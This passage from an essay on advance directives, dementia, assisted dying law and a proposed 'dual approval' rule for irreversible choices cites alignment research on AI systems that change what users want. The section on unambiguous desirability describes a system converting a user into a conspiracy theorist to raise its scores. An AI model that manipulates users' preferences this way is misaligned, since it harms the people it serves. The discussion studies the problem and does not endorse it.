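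Not everyone who writes a directive wants it followed strictly. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much leeway doctors and relatives should have to override their directives if they developed Alzheimer's and overriding them was in their best interests. While 39% wanted to allow none, 31% wanted to allow complete leeway, and the rest wanted something in between. So enforcing every directive to the letter will sometimes defeat the writer's intentions. A form could ask people how strictly they want others to follow it, and what should happen if they later seem happy.

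When a directive's author has answered those questions, Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether something can still be bad for a person who can no longer mind it. Examples such as the deceived husband support Dworkin, but they do not show that such a harm outweighs years of pleasant life.

### Patients who still value things

Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's account of autonomy but argues that he denies patients autonomy too early in their dementia. Dworkin thinks that people with dementia lose their critical interests because they can no longer see their lives as a whole. Jaworska replies that a person can value something without that overview. Valuing goes beyond wanting, because someone who values something thinks she would be wrong to stop caring about it, and her self-respect partly depends on living up to it.

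A man who doesn't know what year it is may still want to take part in Alzheimer's research because he thinks people should help one another, and he would be ashamed to refuse. He needs somebody else to find the study, fill in the forms and drive him there, but his reason for going is his own. Jaworska thinks such a man is still capable of autonomy and those around him should help him act on his values. She adds that Alzheimer's tends to damage the brain structures needed for memory early on, so people may go on valuing things long after they have lost track of their own history.

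On this view, the authority of Margo's directive depends on what her contentment consists of. If she enjoys sandwiches and nothing more, Jaworska's argument does not undermine Dworkin's conclusion. If she wants to live because her grandchildren need her, and would think badly of herself for not caring about them, she has a present critical interest that competes with her old one, and her directive no longer has a special claim to be followed.

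Jaworska's test is easier to pass than the legal test of capacity. The man who volunteers for research might lack capacity under English law to decide about antibiotics, because he could not retain or weigh the information for long enough. A doctor who relied on the legal test alone would treat him as if his only real convictions were in the past.

### Whether Margo wrote the directive

A more radical objection is that Margo may not be the person who signed. If what matters in survival is the overlap of memories, intentions and character, as Parfit thought, severe dementia may leave so little overlap that the person who signed in effect no longer exists. Her directive would then be one person's instruction to withhold medicine from another, which nobody has the right to give.

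Allen Buchanan's *Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem* (1988) replies that only an enormous loss ends a person's existence. Margo has lost a lot, but by any modest threshold for remaining the same person, she is still the woman who signed. Buchanan adds that damage severe enough to end the signer's existence would usually leave nobody who counted as a person. The signer's surviving interests could then prevail, much as a dead woman's wishes about her property do. This argument is less reassuring when a patient falls just short of being a person but can still enjoy things like a meal.

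The identity objection also has consequences that few people accept. If the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, the nursing home is spending her savings on a stranger, and the person her children visit is not their mother.

Defenders of directives can also reply that a directive is like a contract. Even if the person who signed it no longer exists, her doctors and family still made her a promise, and a promise can outlive the person who receives it. The nobleman's wife reasons this way when she concludes that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from the promise she made to the young man.

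The comparison explains why the doctors might owe the author something, but not why Margo should go without antibiotics to honor it. Two people cannot agree between themselves to deny treatment to a third. A defender could say that everyone joins the same bargain, gaining control over the end of their life in exchange for being bound by their own instructions if they develop dementia. But if Margo is a new person, the instructions bind her even though she never had that control. The contractual reply therefore works only if she is the same person as the author, in which case it is unnecessary.

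### Refusing treatment in England and Wales

In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows an adult with capacity to refuse a specified treatment in advance. If her refusal is valid and applicable when the treatment is proposed, it has the same effect as if she had capacity and refused it then. A doctor who treats her anyway may be liable. Under the Act's code of practice, she cannot refuse basic care in advance, such as the offer of food and drink by mouth.

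Validity concerns whether the decision still stands. She can withdraw it while she has capacity, and needn't do so in writing. It also lapses if she later gives someone a lasting power of attorney covering the same treatment, or does "anything else clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision.

An advance refusal is applicable only if the person now lacks capacity, the proposed treatment is the one she named, and any circumstances she specified exist. It does not apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that something she did not anticipate has happened and that it would have affected her decision. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must also have stated in writing that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk, and both she and a witness must have signed.

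The High Court considered a patient's conduct after an advance refusal in *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), two years before Parliament passed the Act. A young Jehovah's Witness had refused blood in writing but had since become engaged to a Muslim man, promised to convert to his faith and stopped attending Witness meetings. When she fell critically ill and could not speak for herself, the judge let doctors give her a transfusion. The case is easier than Margo's because the woman's conduct had shown a change of conviction while she was still competent.

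Suppose Margo made a valid refusal of antibiotics, now has pneumonia, and tells a nurse that she wants to get better. She lacks the capacity to withdraw the refusal. A lawyer could still argue that her plea counts as inconsistent conduct, because the Act expressly requires capacity for withdrawal but not for inconsistent conduct. The lawyer could also argue that she never anticipated being happy. Both arguments would be much weaker if Margo had written that the refusal should apply even if she seemed happy and asked for treatment.

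The treating clinician first judges whether an advance refusal is valid and applicable, and the Court of Protection can settle a dispute. The Act protects a doctor who treats because she is not satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and one who withholds treatment because she reasonably believes it does. Doctors may keep the patient alive while the court decides. In practice, these rules favour treatment when there is doubt, but a clear refusal can still apply even if the patient is now content.

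### Requests to die in the Netherlands

An advance request for death needs a different legal basis from an advance refusal of care. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people have always had a right to refuse care, but that assisted dying requires an exemption from the criminal law because it actively ends a life (openparliament.ca). Under Dworkin's argument, the two documents have similar authority, and Margo would die under either, but legislators have attached many more conditions to requests.

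The Dutch euthanasia law, in force since 2002, lets a doctor act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient who can no longer express her will, as long as she was competent when she wrote it. The doctor may refuse. Before acting, the doctor must be satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement and that there is no reasonable alternative, and must consult at least one independent doctor. A regional committee reviews the case afterwards.

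In 2016 a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's. The woman had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a home for people with dementia, but also that it should happen when she thought the time was right. In the home she often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was not yet so bad. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When the woman tried to get up during the procedure, her family held her and the doctor continued.

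Prosecutors argued that the doctor should have asked the woman whether she still wanted to die. A court in The Hague disagreed, and in April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court let that judgement stand. It held that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if all the legal requirements are met. The doctor may interpret an unclear request according to what the patient intended when she wrote it, and need not ask her to confirm the time and manner of her death if she cannot understand the question. But the doctor may not proceed if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she had in mind.

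Dutch law therefore treats a patient's present resistance as evidence, not as an automatic veto. The doctor has to decide whether a patient who pulls away is objecting to death, objecting to a needle or reacting without purpose. A contented Margo would be safe from euthanasia for another reason, because a doctor could hardly find that she was suffering unbearably.

The ruling makes such deaths lawful, but doctors may still be unwilling to carry them out. A critic of advance requests told Canadian parliamentarians that most Dutch physicians are now reluctant because of the uncertainty and what the act involves, and warned that legalisation would give patients false hope (openparliament.ca).

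### Quebec, Ottawa and Alberta

Canada already had a narrow form of advance consent for people close to death. Audrey Parker, who had terminal cancer, scheduled her assisted death earlier than she wanted because she feared losing capacity before her preferred date. Bill C-7, which became law in 2021, let patients in her position waive the requirement to consent again immediately before the procedure, according to the Department of Justice Canada's background to the bill. But a practitioner could not go ahead if the patient showed refusal or resistance by words, sounds or gestures.

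People with dementia can face Parker's problem years before they would otherwise die. The campaign group Dying With Dignity says that some have chosen an assisted death while they could still consent, and so lost time with their families. Refusing to honour advance requests can therefore also cause irreversible loss.

Quebec began accepting advance requests for medical assistance in dying on 30 October 2024. *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) explains that a capable adult must first have a diagnosis of a serious and incurable illness that will probably take away her capacity. She describes the symptoms at which she would want to die, and the province stores her request in a registry. Clinicians must find that she repeatedly shows those symptoms and have grounds to believe that she is suffering unbearably before they act on the request.

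She can also name a trusted third person, who tells clinicians about the request when she loses capacity and alerts them when the symptoms seem to have appeared. According to *Breaking down Bill C-41* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026), clinicians must respect any sign that she refuses or resists the procedure. They may first assess whether the behaviour is a refusal, because an ordinary reaction to touch or to an intravenous line does not count as one.

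Quebec had registered 3,463 requests by 4 October 2026, or about 150 a month. That month the health ministry had no figure for how many had led to a death, and expected the province's commission on end-of-life care to report one later in the autumn. The registrations show that people want the option, but are little evidence of how often clinicians find the conditions satisfied or how often patients resist.

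Quebec allowed advance requests for assisted dying without a change in federal criminal law. CTV News' *Ottawa will not challenge Quebec MAID law that allows advance requests* quotes federal ministers as saying that assisted dying on an advance request was still an offence. Quebec's prosecution service had directed prosecutors not to authorise charges in cases that met its conditions.

Bill C-41, which the federal government introduced on 27 October 2026, would remove the conflict. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, says that it would permit advance requests only in provinces and territories that have passed laws for administering them safely. The patient would have to make her request after a diagnosis and while she can still give informed consent. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests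 for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) adds that she would have to be suffering intolerably when she receives MAID, even if every condition in her request has been met.

MPs voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to the House of Commons justice committee, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). The committee was still considering it on 25 November, when the BC Humanist Association submitted its brief, *Remove Exclusion*. The bill would also keep mental illness alone from qualifying anyone for MAID. Morrison reports in *Liberals limit debate on assisted dying bill as Conservatives call for changes* (2026) that the bill must pass both houses before 17 March to stop that exclusion from expiring. Conservatives want to split the bill so that Parliament can spend longer on advance requests.

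Alberta has taken the opposite position in its Safeguards for Last Resort Termination of Life Act, which bars all advance requests. The Act received royal assent on 14 May 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada, but as of mid-November the province had not brought it into force. A spokesperson for the responsible minister said that ending the life of someone who can no longer confirm their wishes raises profound concerns about consent. Under the Act, what Margo wrote at 50 would have no effect, however carefully she had considered it.

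The suffering requirement in Quebec's law and in Bill C-41 appears to protect a contented Margo, but doctors disagree about what counts as suffering. Samir Sinha, a Toronto geriatrician, told The Canadian Press that he sees no difficulty when a patient is plainly miserable in the way she foresaw. He is nervous about the patient who seems happy but no longer recognises her children, the condition set out in her request. Laurent Boisvert, who provides MAID in Quebec, thinks her request still expresses her true wishes, and that losing what she valued is "the real suffering".

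Boisvert in effect interprets the word through Dworkin's critical interests. If clinicians adopt his reading, the requirement adds little to the request, because the symptoms the patient listed will usually be the losses she dreaded. If they look for distress she can feel now, the requirement allows her present interests, in Dresser's sense, to stop the procedure. Carolino (2026), in *Lawyer should champion patient rights in advance requests for MAID*, reports a related objection to the requirement from Dying With Dignity Canada, which is concerned that the assessment of intolerable suffering would be subjective.

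### An earlier request and no present refusal

| | What the earlier document does | Who judges whether its conditions hold | What the patient's present opposition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: refusal of treatment | Binds doctors like a competent refusal made today | The clinician, or the Court of Protection in a dispute | Does not withdraw the refusal, but may cast doubt on whether it still stands |
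| Netherlands: request for euthanasia | Permits a doctor to act | The doctor, after consulting an independent doctor | Counts as evidence that the request no longer fits |
| Quebec: request for MAID | Permits clinicians to act | Clinicians | Stops the procedure, unless they judge that it is not a refusal |
| Bill C-41: request for MAID | Permits practitioners to act, where the province agrees | Practitioners | Stops the procedure, though they may try again if unsure |
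| Alberta's Act: request for MAID | Nothing | Nobody | Makes no difference, since the request has no effect |

Under both Quebec's law and Bill C-41, the patient must have asked for death while competent and must not refuse it when the time comes. She can start the process only while competent, but once she has dementia she can still stop it without giving a reason or having the capacity to make a medical decision. This resembles Sun's view that a frightened person on a cliff can withdraw consent just by saying no.

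Requiring only that the patient not resist is a less demanding test than requiring her to agree both when she writes the directive and when it is carried out. A patient who sits quietly while a doctor prepares an injection may have no idea what is about to happen, so her silence is not approval. Her earlier request has to supply all of the consent, and the absence of a struggle will not satisfy someone who, like Ferrier, doubts that a directive can do that.

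The protection also depends on giving her a real chance to refuse. If a doctor first puts a sedative in her coffee, she is much less likely to resist, and her calm is no longer evidence of what she wants. Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Dementia Justice Canada, a charity quoted by Carolino, complains that Bill C-41 sets no limit on how often a practitioner may try again after being unsure whether a patient's words, sounds or gestures were a refusal. Suppose a patient resists ambiguously on 70% of days and is placid on the rest, with each day independent of the others. A practitioner willing to try on five days would have about an 83% chance of finding her placid at least once.

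Dementia Justice Canada wants the law to give each patient an independent, publicly funded lawyer before anyone acts on an advance request. Quebec's trusted third person instead makes sure clinicians know about the earlier request. Magennis and Carlson worry that without such a person, or a duty on clinicians to check the registry, requests under Bill C-41 could go unnoticed. They also point out that relatives who report a request may feel they are authorising the death. A law could reasonably provide for both roles, since the trusted person protects the patient's earlier wishes and the lawyer protects the patient as they are now.

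Both parts of the test come from the person herself. She wrote the request, and years later she either pulls her arm away or does not. Clinicians may have to interpret an unclear gesture, but it is still something she did. A model that predicted, when she signed, how she would later react would supply neither part. If it gave a 98% chance that she would not resist and she did, Quebec's clinicians would have to stop. If it predicted resistance and she showed none, the prediction would not count as a refusal.

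Margo's doctors can wait to see what the later Margo wants, because the irreversible act would happen while she is there to stop it. Ana's case does not allow this kind of test, because she wants her operation at 28 and will not be able to stop it at 40.

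## Dual approval: requiring consent from the person and from a model of the later self

Dual approval would give Ana's later self a say by allowing the operation only if both Ana and a model of that later self approve. No hospital or legislature appears to have adopted such a rule, and nobody seems to have published a full proposal for one. The rule could therefore be designed in different ways, and the details would decide many cases.

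### What the rule has to specify

Ana would first request the operation, and her gynaecologist would check that she has capacity and that nobody is pressuring her, because an invalid request gives the model nothing to approve. Ana would then hand over the data the model needs, which might be only her age and medical history or include ten years of private messages. The hospital would have to decide what happens if she declines. If it treats missing data as a missing approval, a woman who withholds her data to protect her privacy cannot have the operation.

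Somebody must also choose which later self the model represents. Suppose it gives an 8% chance that Ana will wish the operation undone at 30, a 20% chance at 40 and a 5% chance at 60, and the hospital blocks any operation when that chance is 10% or more. Ana can go ahead if the model represents her at 30 or 60, but not at 40. The hospital must also choose what the model assumes about her later circumstances. A model that assumes Ana will meet someone who wants children will produce a different probability from one that averages over all the lives she might lead.

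The wording of the question matters just as much. At 40, Ana might wish she could undo the operation and still think the hospital was right to leave the choice to her. The operation would then be blocked if the model predicts her answer to "Do you wish you could reverse it?" but allowed if it predicts her answer to "Should we have refused you?" The second question is closer to a vote on the decision, but surveys of sterilised women ask something closer to the first, so that is what a model could learn to predict.

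A chatbot that spoke as Ana at 40 would also need a cut-off. If it objected in one conversation out of five on average, the chance of at least one objection in five conversations would be 67%, so without a cut-off the hospital could get the answer it wanted by choosing how often to ask.

Any cut-off depends on a judgement about how much regret matters. A hospital that refuses to operate when the chance of regret is above 10% is acting as though the harm of a regretted operation were nine times the benefit of a welcome one, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Dual approval therefore still requires whoever sets the cut-off to weigh one self against another, as Pettigrew's formula does.

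If Ana's decision and the model's output differ, the operation does not happen. The rule should say how soon she can apply again and how she can appeal. She might point to an error in her records or ask a panel to approve the operation anyway. If the panel can do that, the model's output can send her case to the panel but is not a veto.

| | The model approves | The model objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for the operation | The operation may go ahead | No operation |
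| Ana declines the operation | No operation | No operation |

The model's answer matters only in the top row, where it can block an operation that Ana has agreed to. If Ana declines the operation, it doesn't go ahead, even if the model gives a 95% chance that she would be glad of it.

That safeguard works only if the rule covers interventions and not refusals. *Saving Machines From Themselves* (Suber, 2002), an essay on whether intelligent machines should be free to rewrite their own code, mentions an 85-year-old with cancer who turns down chemotherapy, preferring a shorter life to a longer one on painful drugs. That choice is irreversible too. If it required a model's approval, the model could force chemotherapy on the patient by withholding it.

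### The case for a second signature

Ana at 40 will have to live with the result, but she cannot object before the decision is made. People who cannot speak for themselves usually get a representative, such as a guardian or a lawyer. A veto is a small power to give a representative, because it cannot force Ana to have surgery, and if the veto is a mistake, she can usually ask again.

Some existing rules work the same way. Under the Iowa court's rule, neither former partner can use their frozen embryos without the other's agreement. Quebec does not allow an assisted death on an advance request if the patient now refuses it. In both cases, disagreement leaves things as they are. Dual approval would do the same for Ana, and because her own refusal would be final, it is much less threatening than a rule that counted a forecast as consent.

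However, the former husband and the patient who pulls her arm away are real people who have objected, whereas an objection from the model is an estimate of what someone might say. The argument so far supports giving the later self a veto, but it supports giving the model one only if it can stand in for her.

A regret score of 20% is hard to treat as a refusal by Ana's later self, since by the model's own estimate four out of five of the women she might become would have signed. A lawyer who thought her client would probably agree to something should not veto it on the client's behalf. Similarly, a model that faithfully represented the later self would block the procedure only when regret was more likely than not. A hospital that sets its cut-off at 10% is protecting a minority of possible women from a serious loss at the expense of the majority. That may be defensible, but the hospital could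 not justify it by saying that Ana's later self had refused.

### Unambiguous desirability

The formal work closest to dual approval comes from research on AI systems that can change what their users want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences such a system should serve when those preferences change over time. In their model, each set of preferences a person might have, written θ, has its own way of scoring everything the system does, so one course of action can have several total scores, one for each θ.

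A policy, written π, tells the system what to do in every situation, and EU_θ(π) is the total score that θ would lead the person to expect from it. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

A set of preferences is reachable if some policy could lead the person to have it. Requiring approval under every reachable set gives a veto to many more selves than dual approval does, including selves that would exist only if the system acted in a particular way.

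In the paper's main example, an AI system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, and he scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he scores each later one at +100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, three rounds of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The system will therefore convert him, and each further round adds another 100.

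This policy fails the test of unambiguous desirability because Bob would prefer inaction under one of his two sets of preferences. All three rounds are bad by his original preferences, for a total of −300, although the total is +300 by his new ones. Even a single conspiracy theory fails, at −100 by his original preferences, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

Doing nothing always passes, since policies are judged against doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaker called Pareto efficiency. The system must choose a passing policy for which no other passing policy is better under at least one set of preferences and no worse under the rest. The tie-breaker helps only if something besides doing nothing passes, and they warn that in many domains nothing else may.

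They compare this rule with seven others and find serious faults in all of them. A system that judges by the person's final preferences has an incentive to change them, while judging by the initial preferences can trap the person in them. For example, a therapy chatbot that serves Charlie's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. Requiring agreement avoids both problems, but it would also stop the chatbot from helping Charlie out of those thoughts if his initial preferences were against it.

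In Ana's case, the test is stricter than any cut-off. One of the women she could become would rather she had not had the operation, so the operation fails the test. It would still fail if the chance of her becoming that woman were one in ten thousand, whereas dual approval at least tolerates some risk. A better forecast would change the result only if it ruled that woman out completely.

The answer also depends on what counts as inaction. If the hospital is the actor, inaction means not operating, and Ana's operation fails the test. But Carroll and colleagues compare an AI system with a world in which that system does not exist. Without a screening model, Ana would have her operation, so blocking her is the intervention. Because Ana at 28 would rather the hospital had no such model, the veto fails the test. The same principle can therefore forbid either the operation or the veto, depending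 on how inaction is defined, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it can be hard to define in practice.

### Looser tests

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also expect that following unambiguous desirability would often mean doing nothing. They propose limiting how strongly the later person may reject what happened. At a chosen time T, the person looks back with preferences θ_T, and D(τ; θ_T) measures her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events τ. A system's policy is admissible only if D stays within a set tolerance.

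D is high when the later person thinks some readily available change would have been better. This improves on asking about regret. Ana at 40 might be sorry that she can't conceive and still think no other contraceptive would have suited her, or she might think she should have had a removable device. Only the second answer is a strong criticism of the decision. But Kanwal and Tran leave T and the tolerance open, so they give no guidance to a hospital that could get opposite answers from the same woman at 40 and at 60.

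A different approach is to disregard some changes of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements, separates legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. To use this distinction, a hospital would need to know why Ana would change her mind, which it can't learn from a score of 20%.

With software, it may be possible to consult both selves directly. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) suggests preserving an earlier state of an AI system and having both the earlier and later states evaluate the same outcomes, to distinguish between different histories that end in the same approval. The paper does not assume that earlier choices always prevail. Suber imagines a machine that tests a change on a copy of itself before deciding whether to adopt it. The original and the copy might then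 each want to erase the other. So even if Ana could meet her actual 40-year-old self, they might disagree, and someone would still have to decide between them.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose 1,000 women apply for the operation and 200 of them would regret it. The model flags 70% of those 200 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 800. The hospital blocks everyone the model flags. The table compares this with a group in which only 50 women would regret the operation.

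| | 200 would regret it | 50 would regret it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, and would have regretted it | 140 | 35 |
| Blocked, but would not have regretted it | 160 | 190 |
| Total blocked | 300 | 225 |
| Allowed, and come to regret it | 60 | 15 |
| Allowed, and do not regret it | 640 | 760 |

Of the blocked women, 53% in the first group and 84% in the second would have been content with the operation. The model performs equally well in both groups, but the second has fewer women who would regret the operation and more contented women to flag by mistake. This matters for Ana because the figures from Hillis and colleagues put her close to the first group if a forecaster goes by her age, and close to the second if the forecaster goes by her having no children.

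For each regretted operation the veto prevents, the hospital turns away women who would have been glad of the operation, about 1.1 in the first group and 5.4 in the second. If the hospital values all the women equally, the veto does more good than harm in the second group only if preventing one regretted operation outweighs refusing those 5.4 women.

A higher cut-off would wrongly block many fewer women, but it would also protect fewer of those who would regret the operation. For example, a stricter rule might flag 40% of the women who would regret it and 5% of the rest. In the first group, which has 1,000 women, the rule would block 120, 40 of them wrongly, and miss 120 who would regret the operation. These rates are invented, and real models might do better or worse.

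The hospital would also notice wrong approvals much more easily than wrong refusals. Some of the 60 women it failed to stop will ask for a reversal, but the 160 it wrongly blocked never had the operation, so none of them can prove she would have been content with it. Administrators who learn only from the women who ask for reversals will be tempted to keep lowering the cut-off, and their records will not show how many more women this wrongly blocks.

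### Warnings and voluntary vetoes

A hospital could keep the model but let Ana override it, so that its forecast serves as a warning. Ana may know things about herself that the model doesn't account for. If the flagged women who withdraw are mainly those who already had doubts, the warning will prevent a good deal of regret without stopping many women who would have been content with the operation. But it may deter women equally whether or not they would have regretted the operation. If 30% of the 300 flagged women withdrew in this way, 42 would avoid an operation they would have regretted and 48 would give up one they would not have regretted.

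In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how simulated later selves affect decisions. They asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to describe a decision they had not yet made and its two options, such as applying to law school or medical school. Most participants then talked to one or more AI-generated versions of themselves, 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice. Each version had supposedly lived with one of the options. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

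Of the participants who met an older self for each option, 34.2% changed their choice, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Meeting only one older self seemed to make people more likely to choose that self's option. For example, 18.4% moved to the first option after meeting the self who had taken it, compared with 8.1% of the control group. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so this difference could be due to chance. Some participants also met a third self, who had taken an option the system had invented. Of these, 20.0% adopted the new option, compared with 2.7% of the control group.

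Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed these older selves to describe the best realistic version of each life, not to forecast it, and nobody knows whether the people who switched chose better. But the results suggest that a conversation with an older self can do much more than convey a probability. If the hospital let Ana talk only to a regretful version of herself at 40, it would be pressuring her, even if she could override the warning. It would be fairer to let her talk to a contented version as well, and to tell her that the contented one is four times as likely, according to the model.

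Ana could also agree to a veto before she sees her score. Suber discusses a similar arrangement for a machine that might botch a change to its own code. Restoring the machine from a back-up is permissible if it agreed to this beforehand and defined "botched" clearly enough that the restoration carries out its own will. If it never agreed, and is competent and pleased with what it has become, restoring it is paternalistic. Suber compares this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim.

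By this standard, Ana would have to choose the age, the question and the cut-off herself, and ticking a box marked "I accept the model's decision" would not be enough. She would also have to decide whether she can back out. If she can cancel the veto as soon as she sees the score, it is only a warning, but if she can never cancel it, she has bound herself in the way Mill distrusted. Letting her cancel after a delay would be a reasonable compromise, like the 21 days it takes to leave Virginia's list of people who have barred themselves from buying guns.

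A voluntary veto might also lead to fewer mistakes, because the women who sign up are likely to be the ones who doubt themselves. If half of 1,000 volunteers would regret the operation, the model in the table would block 450 of those 500 and wrongly block only 100 of the others.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period makes a model unnecessary because the real person can decide again later, though only slightly later. The main example is the 30-day federal wait for sterilisation, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also applies to Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The wait was still in force in April 2026, according to the State of Oregon's *Sterilization Consent Guide* (2026).

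*Association between neighborhood disadvantage and fulfillment of desired postpartum sterilization* explains that the rule is a response to the coerced sterilisation of poor women and women of colour. A month's wait is a sensible protection against coercion because it gives a woman time to get away from whoever talked her into signing. It is a poor test for the regret the model predicts for Ana, because still wanting the operation after 30 days shows little about what she will want at 40. A longer wait would show more, but it would also be closer to a refusal, and waiting until she is 40 would take twelve years.

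Even a 30-day wait can have that effect. About half of US tubal operations take place during the hospital stay for a birth. To have one then, a Medicaid patient must sign the consent form during prenatal care, at least 30 days ahead, according to *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception*. A woman who first sees a doctor late in her pregnancy may have to go home without the operation.

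*Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that 30–50% of US patients who want sterilisation after giving birth leave hospital without it, which is more than 350,000 people a year. Some have medical problems, some can't get an operating room, and some decide to put it off. But in several studies the most common reason was the lack of a valid Medicaid consent form.

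It is hard to say how much of this the wait causes. Medicaid patients are less likely than privately insured ones to get the operation they want, but *Association between neighborhood disadvantage* found that the gap was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between patients and between physicians. The paper suggests that Medicaid status may partly be a proxy for other factors, such as inadequate prenatal care. The waiting period could still contribute to the gap, because patients need prenatal care to sign the form on time.

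Supporters of waiting periods might still hope that these make harsher rules unnecessary. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested this with 2,702 people in the United States, who could each limit how many boxes another person opened in a gamble. The gambler could otherwise open up to 25 boxes, each worth $20, but one contained a "curveball" that wiped out all the winnings. Some rule-makers learned that the gambler would decide at once, others that he would have a day to think, and others that he could revise his decision a day later.

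The rule-makers expected the gambler to open about one box fewer if he had a day to think, and most of them thought that people opened too many. Yet their average cap was about the same whether he decided at once (17.4 boxes), had a day to think (17.7) or could revise his decision (17.3). A fourth group of rule-makers could impose the one-day wait themselves, and 38.7% did, but their caps were just as tight as those of the rest of the group. In this group, 78.0% restricted the gambler in some way, compared with 67.9% of those who could only cap an immediate decision.

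Grossmann notes that the result may not carry over to more emotional decisions, such as buying a gun or having an abortion, and that the rule-makers gave up nothing by adding a second restriction. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that a hospital with a waiting period would drop its veto.

### When blocking does the irreversible harm

The case for a veto relies on a blocked woman being able to request sterilisation again, but she may become pregnant first. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study in which 17% of high-risk patients who could not get sterilised after giving birth became pregnant again during 27 months of follow-up. Ana's risk may well be lower, because she could use an intrauterine device while she waits. But if the same rate applied to the 160 women whom the hospital wrongly blocked, about 27 would become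 pregnant.

Three of the four outcomes under dual approval are "no operation", but refusing the operation isn't always safe. For Ana, it might mean another year of contraception or a child she never wanted. The Ana who is raising that child at 35 is as much a later self as the Ana who, at 40, regrets being sterilised, but nobody used the model to predict whether she would approve of the refusal.

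The hospital could use the model to forecast whether Ana would regret going without the operation. If the chance were 60%, her later self would count as objecting to both options at a 10% cut-off. Neither option would then have both selves' approval, and a rule that falls back on "no operation" would choose the one her later self is more likely to reject. It would be better to count the forecast as an objection only when the operation is more likely to cause regret than going without it. This would remove the automatic preference for inaction, but it would still ignore how bad each regret would be.

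A defender of the veto might reply that a hospital is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent. That may explain why a surgeon hesitates to operate, but it is a weaker defence of a rule that stops a willing surgeon from treating a willing patient, because the hospital intervenes when it enforces the rule.

Dual approval is more plausible when a person loses little by waiting. If a model objects to a man's plan to tattoo his face, he can apply again next year, and all he loses is a year with the tattoo. Fernando could lose more if a model blocks his irrevocable gift of a tenth of his pension. He could keep the money and give it away later, but he expects to turn against the idea when he retires, and he could then spend the money without anyone's approval.

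## Whether accuracy gives a prediction authority: the dispute over patient preference predictors

Dual approval would let a model of a person's later self block something she wants now, whereas the models bioethicists have discussed for nearly twenty years are for patients who have lost the capacity to decide about their treatment. Bioethicists disagree about whether an accurate prediction of such a patient's choice may determine her treatment or may only help someone else decide.

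*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped one morning. The lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep her alive.

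In many countries, whoever decides for S should try to choose what she would choose if she could. This standard, called substituted judgment, is hard to apply when the patient never discussed the matter. Relatives find the responsibility distressing, and in studies using hypothetical cases, about a third of their guesses are wrong. Supporters of preference predictors think an algorithm could help them do better.

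### Two kinds of predictor

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a predictor based on a survey of a representative sample of adults. Each person would answer 110 to 130 questions, mostly about themselves, including their age, education, religion, health, mood and experience of hospitals. A few would be about general goals, such as whether they would rather be free of pain or mentally alert.

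In the remaining questions, respondents would say whether they would want treatment in particular circumstances. Each scenario would specify how impaired the patient's mind already was, how burdensome the treatment would be, what condition it might leave her in, how likely that outcome was and how long it would last. Some older questionnaires leave out much of this. For example, they include a question about whether someone with Alzheimer's disease would want gallbladder surgery, but don't give the likely result.

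A statistical model would then link people's characteristics to their answers. Given S's details and prognosis, it would estimate which option she would most likely prefer. Rid and Wendler would use the model only when nobody knew what the patient would want and the best treatment for her was also unclear.

They considered three roles for the result, summarised in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). It could be an aid to discussion, which doctors and relatives could ignore; a weak default, which doctors would follow unless a relative objected; or a strong default, which doctors would follow unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. A weak default would not resolve the dispute about S, because whatever the prediction, either her husband or her parents would object.

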